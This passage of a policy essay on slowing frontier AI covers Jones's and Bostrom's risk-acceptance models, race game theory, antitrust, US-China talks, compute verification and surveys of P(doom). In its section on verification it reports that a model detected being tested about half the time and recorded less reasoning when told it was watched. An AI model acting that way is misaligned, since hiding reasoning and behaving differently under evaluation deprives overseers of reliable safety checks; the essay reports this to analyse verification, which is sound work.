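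With a 1 per cent risk, the limit is 10 divided by 1, or 10. People start out valuing a year of life at six times their consumption, so they should run the AI until they are rich enough to value it at ten times. With a 2 per cent risk, the limit is five, which they have already passed, so they should switch the AI off at once. Jones called these two risks "completely made up" and used them only to show how the model works.

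How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists represent with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same as the last, and people would run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and they would stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent risk.

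Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble that people can take now or refuse for ever. These are the highest risks of extinction that they should accept:

| What AI delivers if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

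With γ at 2 or more, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than 10 per cent growth, because a person can enjoy only so much consumption. Longer life justifies far more risk. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people could rationally accept a large risk to gain the extra century. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore accept little risk, but might accept a lot if they expected it to extend lives greatly.

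None of these figures is an estimate of how long to wait. A person who would accept a 29 per cent risk if the only alternative were never to have AI should still wait a year if waiting would cut the risk to 20 per cent. Jones acknowledged that he had left out the possibility of delaying AI until it was safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was optimal in some cases.

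The same limitation explains Jones's most surprising result. He found that if people discounted the future less and AI halved the death rate, they should accept a risk of about 90 per cent, even though one might expect concern for future generations to make them more cautious. The acceptable risk is so high because, if people refuse AI for ever, every future generation lives half as long as it would with AI, and that loss grows without limit. If they only wait a year, later generations still get their longer lives, so the result gives no reason to hurry.

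Jones's assumptions do, however, allow a rough estimate of the economic loss from a delay. If AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent, waiting a year leaves people about 8 per cent poorer at each later date than they would have been. With his value of life and discount rate, the delay must lower the probability of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to offset this loss if γ is 1, and by about 0.2 points if γ is 2. Adding the 0.7 points for AI that prevents every death gives a total of roughly 1 to 1.5 points a year. This estimate is high because it assumes both an end to all death and a fivefold rise in growth, yet Amodei and Hinton would probably think a year used well could lower the risk by that much.

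### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom considered only the interests of people already alive, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Without superintelligence, people now alive can expect to live another 40 years on average. If a safe superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately therefore gives them longer lives on average than never launching it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

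As with Jones's figures, these limits apply to a choice between now and never. Bostrom went on to ask how long people should wait if the risk shrinks by a constant fraction each year. His results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

| Risk if launched now | Risk shrinks 1% a year | Risk shrinks 10% a year | Risk shrinks 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 months |
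| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people die during the delay for little gain in safety, and if it improves very quickly, the safety work is finished soon and a long delay is unnecessary.

Bostrom's waits are short partly because he overstated how many people die during them. He assumed that one person in 40 dies each year, to match an average remaining life of 40 years. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so his figure is reasonable over several decades, but it is much too high for the next few years. At a risk of 20 per cent, his formula implies that another year of waiting must cut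 the risk by 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 0.7 under the simple rule.

Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year. Bostrom would wait eight months and launch with the risk at 19 per cent. Putting the actual death rate into his formula lengthens the wait to nearly 12 years and lowers the risk at launch to 6 per cent. That wait is slightly too long, because the calculation ignores ageing, but about a decade would be closer to the right length than eight months. The case for patience is therefore stronger, on his own person-affecting terms, than his table suggests.

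In the same case, Bostrom found that discounting future years of life at 3 per cent lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years, because the centuries that people hope to gain count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the wait drops to zero. If people also moderately dislike gambling with their lives, the wait is 1.1 years. He concluded that developers should move quickly towards superintelligence and be ready to pause briefly just before they deploy it.

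In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers criticized the paper's moral assumptions more than its mathematics. Jan Kulveit objected that living people want long and pleasant lives for themselves, but also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom had left out futures worse than death, such as one in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else forever. Counting such futures would increase the harm that caution prevents, so a lower level of risk would justify waiting.

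Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view only part of the truth about ethics and was working out what follows from it. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in distant centuries. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait for superintelligence.

### Those who think pacing is too little

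Some people reject pacing because they think the danger warrants a much stronger response. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that he accused both of gambling with people's lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. According to Bostrom, they would accept superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically enhanced scientists might guide humanity towards it.

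They disagree with Amodei about premise 3, though they want to go more slowly than he does. He thinks a year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. If alignment instead needs decades of work, developers would face almost the same danger after a year or two.

Even Bostrom's calculation supports a long wait if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger. At an initial risk of 99 per cent, he would wait 35 years if the risk shrank by 1 per cent a year, 58 years if it shrank by 0.1 per cent, and forever if it didn't shrink at all. Someone who takes their estimate seriously therefore can't dismiss a ban just by pointing to the patients AI might save.

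### Building the means now and deciding later

The Institute for Progress makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Fist and Khan want the United States to take inexpensive steps now so that it could slow automated AI research later if the danger proved serious, but they do not argue for slowing down today. They admit that it is still unclear how automation will affect the speed of progress, and that shortages of computing power or diminishing returns to research might keep progress at its present rate. They also think good preparation might let people manage the risks while AI advances faster than it does today.

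Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to choose later, when one knows more. An argument from option value for building the tools for a slowdown needs only a fair chance that the four premises will turn out to be true. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a government will face a situation in which a one-year slowdown would lower the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If AI would otherwise prevent every death, the deaths during the delay would offset 0.7 points of that reduction, leaving a gain of 1.3. Multiplying by the one-in-ten chance gives 0.13 points, or about 10 million lives on average. Building the tools would surely cost far less than saving that many lives is worth.

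The more serious danger is that officials might use the tools badly. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would have helped. Badly written rules might add bureaucracy without making anyone safer. Research on chips and algorithms might continue during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. Or a temporary measure might become permanent because officials kept finding reasons to extend it.

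In the example, there is a nine-in-ten chance that no slowdown will be needed. If officials imposed a needless one-year delay in more than about a fifth of those cases, the lives lost to delay would outweigh the benefit of having the tools. But if AI would prevent only a tenth of all deaths, the tools would be worth having even if officials used them in every one of those cases, provided that each needless slowdown lasted no more than a year. The argument from option value is therefore weakest if a needless slowdown would be hard to end. A law creating the tools could reduce that danger by making every slowdown expire unless legislators voted to renew it.

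## Whether a slowdown can survive competition between companies and countries

A government could accept all four premises, write a careful law and still fail to slow AI, because developers outside its jurisdiction might not slow down. The case for pacing therefore needs a fifth premise, that either enough developers would slow down together or those that slowed down alone could bear the disadvantage. This premise could be false even if the danger is real.

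### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. Both fear an accident, so each prefers both slowing down to both racing. But each company's favorite outcome is to race while the other slows down, and its least favorite is the reverse. The table puts these preferences on an arbitrary scale, with A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B races |
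|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down, and a higher score is a better outcome. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios has used the term for the AI laboratories' predicament. Promises to slow down don't solve it, because each company would gain by breaking its own.

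A penalty for racing can make a slowdown survive competition. Racing gains a company 1 whatever the other company does, so slowing becomes the better choice once the expected penalty for racing is above 1. If a regulator catches a share *q* of violations and imposes a penalty of F, this means *q* × F > 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if the regulator catches more than half of all violations, but the penalty must exceed 10 if the regulator catches one in ten, and no penalty is large enough without any verification.

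Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other for racing. Suppose each slows down until the other races, and then races in every later round. A company that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. Let δ be the weight it gives to each round relative to the one before. A company does at least as well by keeping the agreement if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Most patient companies would meet that condition, but it is harder to meet if cheating stays hidden. If nobody notices for four rounds, δ must be at least 0.76. Recursive self-improvement could make cooperation harder still, because a company that expects the winner of the next round to stay ahead permanently has little reason to fear retaliation.

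Some companies may fear an accident so much that they would not want to race if their rival had slowed down. Replacing each 4 in the table with a 2 represents their preferences. Slowing is then the better choice if the other company slows, and racing is better if it races. With these numbers, a company should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Inspections that raised its confidence above that level could be enough to make it slow down, without any penalties.

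In an essay quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do, because it doesn't have to act on the promise until someone builds the means of verification.

A company with a large lead may not need anyone's cooperation to slow down. If A could slow down for a while and stay ahead, it might get 2 from slowing alone instead of 0. That is more than the 1 it would get from a race, so it would slow down even while B raced. But each month of slowing would use up some of A's lead, so it could not continue indefinitely.

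### What the laboratories face

Automating AI research makes it even harder for a company to slow down while its competitors continue. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If one of them had fully automated its research, it might do several months' work in that time. The reward for racing would grow at the same time as the danger from recursive self-improvement. Investors add to the pressure to continue. Axios reported that about 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

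In 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The provision is a poor deterrent. The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but a rival may not mind if OpenAI lowers its safeguards, and the public would bear much of the harm. The provision could also allow one careless company to lower standards at another.

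Even so, companies have slowed down alone. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic later put off its pretraining. The simplest version of the game predicts that neither would. But the delays lasted only weeks, as we would expect from companies willing to give up a small part of a lead. They are weak evidence about whether a company would wait a year.

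### Antitrust law

The companies could try to escape the dilemma with a binding agreement, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat some, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, and that existing safe harbours give only partial protection.

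Safety is not a reliable defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court called restraining competition for such a reason "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) applies that passage to AI and identifies a possible way round the ruling. A professional body like the American Medical Association might forbid its members to build unsafe AI, and a court might apply the rule of reason if the standard did not directly affect price or output. A speed limit on AI development fits that exception badly because it would directly delay new products.

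Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in the Washington Monthly's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

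Officials of both parties also doubted that the companies needed an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited laboratories to bring him their concerns and pointed to 2014 guidance that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But that guidance doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown would need. Companies could ask the department to review a specific plan in advance, which ProMarket recommends to keep safety coalitions from becoming cartels.

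Four subscribers to AI services have already filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's company) on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when their chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety but object to companies arranging the slowdown among themselves.

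Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle to Amodei's first step than to his second. A company can admit embedded evaluators or delay its own models without making an agreement with a competitor. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start providing assurance about safety. A federal law that limited every company would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

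### The American government

In September, Donald Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor models during training and use, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all. The accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Its measures are voluntary, and it says only that it may make sense to turn them into law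 "over time".

The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. These promises don't directly change the payoff table, because the accord has no penalty for racing. The auditors could still be useful if Congress later imposed a speed limit, because they would already be inside each company, checking how it monitored its models.

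Trump's tone had softened a little by November. At a summit in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He still opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it.

### China and the American lead

Amodei warned in September that the whole world, not only the United States, would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, as TechRadar reported. If he is right, there is a limit to how much of its lead the United States should give up, but that limit isn't necessarily zero. The official in the earlier example puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if American companies keep their lead and 25 per cent if they lose it. If a slowdown would lower both figures by 2 percentage points, she should favour it unless it raised the chance of losing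 the lead by more than 20 points.

How far the United States leads China, and so how much of that lead a slowdown could use up, depends on whether one compares chips or models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's models are closer. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that rivalled the best American models, reportedly with a fraction of the computing power. Opinions differ on how much the overall gap matters. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as he said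 in a discussion reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Let L be the American lead over China, measured in months of progress at the present American speed. If American companies slow to a fraction *s* of that speed while Chinese companies advance at a fraction *c* of it, the lead lasts L / (*c* − *s*) months, provided *c* is larger than *s*.

| American lead | US at half speed, China at full speed | US stopped, China at full speed | US at half speed, China at three-quarters |
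|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 8 months | 32 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 48 months |

Amodei's rule that a slowdown can last no longer than the lead is exact only if American companies stop completely and China continues at full speed. If American companies worked at half speed instead, the slowdown could last twice as long. China might also slow down without any agreement, either because it lacked chips or because its developers had fewer American advances to copy, which would allow a longer slowdown. But the United States would want to end the slowdown before its lead reached zero, so the limits are shorter than those in the table.

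Chip controls lengthen America's lead by slowing China, which makes it easier for American companies to slow down alone. But they make an agreement with China harder to reach. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the détente.

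### What Beijing has said and agreed to

China's first response to Amodei was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The complaint is partly self-interested, but it has merit. Amodei wants democratic countries to agree first, and he wants to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. For China, slowing down on those terms might mean staying in second place permanently. It might then gain no more from a joint slowdown than from a race, in which case better verification would not persuade it to accept.

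Beijing has nevertheless been willing to talk about safety on more equal terms. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Guo now called talks with Washington an "important pathway" for governing AI, though he wanted the United Nations to have the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

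By 11 November, Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI, but VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

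None of this commits either country to slow down. The incident channel would let one government warn the other if, for example, an AI agent broke into computers across the border. Two countries that intended to race would still want such a channel, just as nuclear rivals want a hotline. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

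### What inspectors could verify

An international agreement would probably have to start with computing power, because the equipment is hard to hide. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to finish in 90 days, assuming each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The chips would need tens of megawatts of electricity, as well as cooling and a large building. Inspectors could look for such a site in satellite images and power records, and compare the chips inside it with the manufacturers' sales.

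To verify a training run, an inspector needs records from the data centre or devices that monitor the chips. Knowing where the chips are is not enough, because the same data centre can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A company can also rent chips in another country, which is why the November rules covered remote access. Small runs are much harder to find. An experiment of 10²³ operations needs only 32 of the same chips for 90 days, and they would fit in four servers.

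Algorithmic progress is even harder to see, since a better training method may be a few lines of code. Rodriguez compared a limit on computing power to a limit on a car's fuel, which stops working once engineers build a more efficient engine. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after three years a company under a fixed ceiling could train a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power. The ceiling would therefore have to fall over time to hold capability steady.

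Embedded evaluators could learn much that outsiders cannot, such as whether researchers were using a new model during its waiting period. They might still miss a discovery that only a few people knew about. The arrangement would be far more difficult between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other's evaluators of spying. Limits on recursive self-improvement are therefore easier to enforce within one country than between rival countries, even though rivalry is a main reason for wanting them.

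Another weakness of agreements based on a model's capabilities or safety is that the model may behave differently when tested. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Counting chips avoids this problem because inspectors don't need the model's cooperation.

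### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Opponents of a pause argue that it would make the next advance larger and more dangerous. Manufacturers would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms, creating a surplus, called an overhang, that developers could use all at once when the pause ended.

The longer a company delays training, the more computing power it has when it resumes. If the stock of chips doubles every year, a company has about 3 per cent more after 14 days, 19 per cent more after 90 days, and twice as much after a year. This buildup is therefore a serious objection to a long pause in training but a minor one to Anthropic's two-week wait.

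After a year's pause, AI should be no more advanced than it would have been on that date without one, but people would lose the chance to study the models in between. That loss matters a great deal if Bostrom and Pachocki are right that researchers learn mostly from the newest systems. Governments could reduce it by raising the limit on the size of training runs in steps after a pause instead of removing it all at once. Slower but continuous progress would avoid most of the loss. A pause might also discourage companies from buying chips that they could not use for training, although they would still want many to serve customers.

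### Protection for large companies

Another objection is that safety rules protect the companies rich enough to comply with them. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes the same argument about the White House accord. The accord's six signatories already run safety teams and commission outside evaluations, so if Congress turned it into law, smaller competitors would bear most of the new costs.

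Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. An audit regime costing $20 million a year would equal 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. Lawmakers could exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would help smaller companies, because it would delay the leaders while the others caught up. Whether pacing entrenches incumbents therefore depends on which rule a government chooses. Ferguson's description would fit an agreement among the leaders to divide up the market, but not a limit that slowed only the leaders.

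Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, make users wait before using the model for research, or add safeguards that nobody can remove. A law that required lasting control over the most capable models would in effect forbid their open release, however small the developer. That would be a real loss for people who value open models for research and competition, and exemptions for small companies would not undo it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the danger at a given level of capability justified that loss.

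### Inevitability

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen. He uses the term for recursive self-improvement so fast that AI becomes vastly superhuman almost at once. Halving the speed of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and Smith thinks the delay would achieve little. He believes a sufficiently frightened world could slow AI but not halt it. He supports this by quoting the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that forbidding such powerful technologies "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

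Vinge's argument is strongest against a country that acts alone and has no lead. The history of arms control also supports it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. But advanced AI needs large numbers of chips from a small group of manufacturers, and inspectors could count those chips. And if the leading country slowed down without losing its lead, nobody else would develop advanced AI first.

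Smith's dates also support pacing more than he allows. Under the break-even rule, even if AI would otherwise prevent every death, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 percentage points, and a five-year delay if it lowers it by about 3.7. Even an inevitable event can go better if it comes later. Smith replies that alignment research could not keep up with an intelligence explosion anyway, and that the AI would end up choosing its own values. If so, the extra years would be wasted because premise 3 is false, not because nobody could slow AI down.

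## What a probability of doom states, and what people have put it at

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how large the danger is, and the calculations so far have mostly used Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. Other people have put P(doom) anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Event, period and condition

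A P(doom) has a definite meaning only if the speaker has decided what counts as doom, what period the estimate covers, and what to assume about the future.

"Doom" can mean extinction alone, or it can include a permanent loss of human control over the future. Someone who gives 2 per cent to extinction and another 8 per cent to permanent loss of control can honestly quote either 2 or 10 per cent. Some studies cover much smaller disasters, such as one that kills a million people, which would leave about 99.99 per cent of humanity alive.

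The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines a different event, the point of no return, after which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 50 per cent chance that this point comes within ten years of AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. That isn't a 50 per cent chance of doom, since an AI with that much power might not want to use it against people.

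The period matters because the probability can rise but not fall as the period gets longer. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years implies only that the chance by 2100 is at least 10 per cent. If the chance were 10 per cent in every decade, it would be 27 per cent over 30 years and about 54 per cent by 2100. But the danger may be concentrated in the few years after someone first builds superintelligence, so estimates for different periods can't safely be converted this way.

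The condition probably causes the most confusion. Some people estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe whatever happens, and others the chance that it does so if someone builds superintelligence. Let D be the catastrophe, and S the building of superintelligence by a given date. Then

P(D) = P(D if S) × P(S) + P(D if not S) × (1 − P(S))

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that someone will build superintelligence by a given date, and a 30 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe if they did. If weaker AI poses no such danger, her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. A colleague with the same beliefs might quote 12 per cent while she quotes 30, and listeners would think they disagreed. If both also saw a 5 per cent chance of weaker AI causing a catastrophe in the case where nobody builds superintelligence by then, their overall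 figure would be 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 15 per cent.

People who quote the same number may also disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. One person might give an 80 per cent chance that it is built and a 15 per cent chance that it would then be disastrous. Another might reverse the two figures. Both would put the overall probability of doom at 12 per cent, but if a company were about to switch on a superintelligence, the first would see a 15 per cent risk and the second an 80 per cent risk.

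### What people do about the danger

Some estimates assume that nobody intervenes. Others depend on the speaker's guess about what governments and companies will do, which can change the number a great deal.

In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

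Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent if AI companies carry on unhindered and 10 per cent if governments step in. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her P(doom) is 25 per cent. If she later becomes 80 per cent sure that governments will act, it falls to 16 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about AI. A warning based on a high P(doom) can therefore lower that estimate by persuading governments to act.

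A second person might also say 25 per cent because he thinks the risk is 25 per cent whatever governments do. These two should disagree about pacing, since she expects intervention to reduce the risk by 30 percentage points and he expects it to make no difference. The break-even rule depends on the size of that reduction, which can't be worked out from a single P(doom). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) made a similar point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They wrote that an official can learn little from a 20 per cent forecast about whether a given action would change the probability, and recommended asking forecasters what would happen under different policies.

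Amodei's objection is a good reason to state the condition an estimate depends on, but it doesn't make the numbers meaningless. A doctor can tell a smoker that he has a 15 per cent chance of lung cancer and that he can lower it by quitting. Amodei's own belief that the risks could be very small is also a conditional estimate, though he gives no figure.

People would still disagree to some extent even if every estimate stated the event, period and condition. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI's risks.

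### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 survey, they wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

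| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| AI that outperforms people at every task has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

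The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 per cent, their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 16.2 per cent. The real answers to the first question also had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90 per cent of those answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

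The median describes a typical researcher. For estimating expected deaths, the mean is the better guide if every respondent is considered equally likely to be right, because it gives the very worried their full weight. If AI would otherwise prevent every death, a one-year delay would break even by removing about 15 per cent of the median risk of 5 per cent, or less than 5 per cent of the mean risk of 16.2 per cent. Neither average represents a consensus among the researchers.

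#### Wording

The answers also depend on how the survey worded the question. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second question in the table should have drawn lower answers than the first, but it drew slightly higher ones. The share of people who said at least 10 per cent differed by only four percentage points between the two groups, which could be chance. The median still doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, because people favour round numbers and few choose a figure between those two.

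The fourth question shows a larger effect. Its mean was 9 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the first, even though it assumes that extremely capable AI exists, which ought to make extinction more likely. Respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, which is probably why they gave the worst one less than when they considered it alone.

Wording had an even stronger effect on the researchers' forecasts of when AI would outperform people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but it did not reach 50 per cent for every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

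#### Who answered

Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and 47 per cent of those who did gave a figure of at least 10 per cent on the first question. That is about 7 per cent of everyone invited. The share among all invited researchers would be about 7 per cent if everyone who didn't take part would have given a lower figure, and about 92 per cent if they would all have given at least 10 per cent.

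Neither extreme is believable, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that the bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The researchers paid participants to give people with no special interest a reason to reply, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5 per cent as everyone else, so worried researchers who sought out the survey can't be responsible for that figure. People who find the subject silly might still be more likely to ignore the email, and the researchers have no way to count them.

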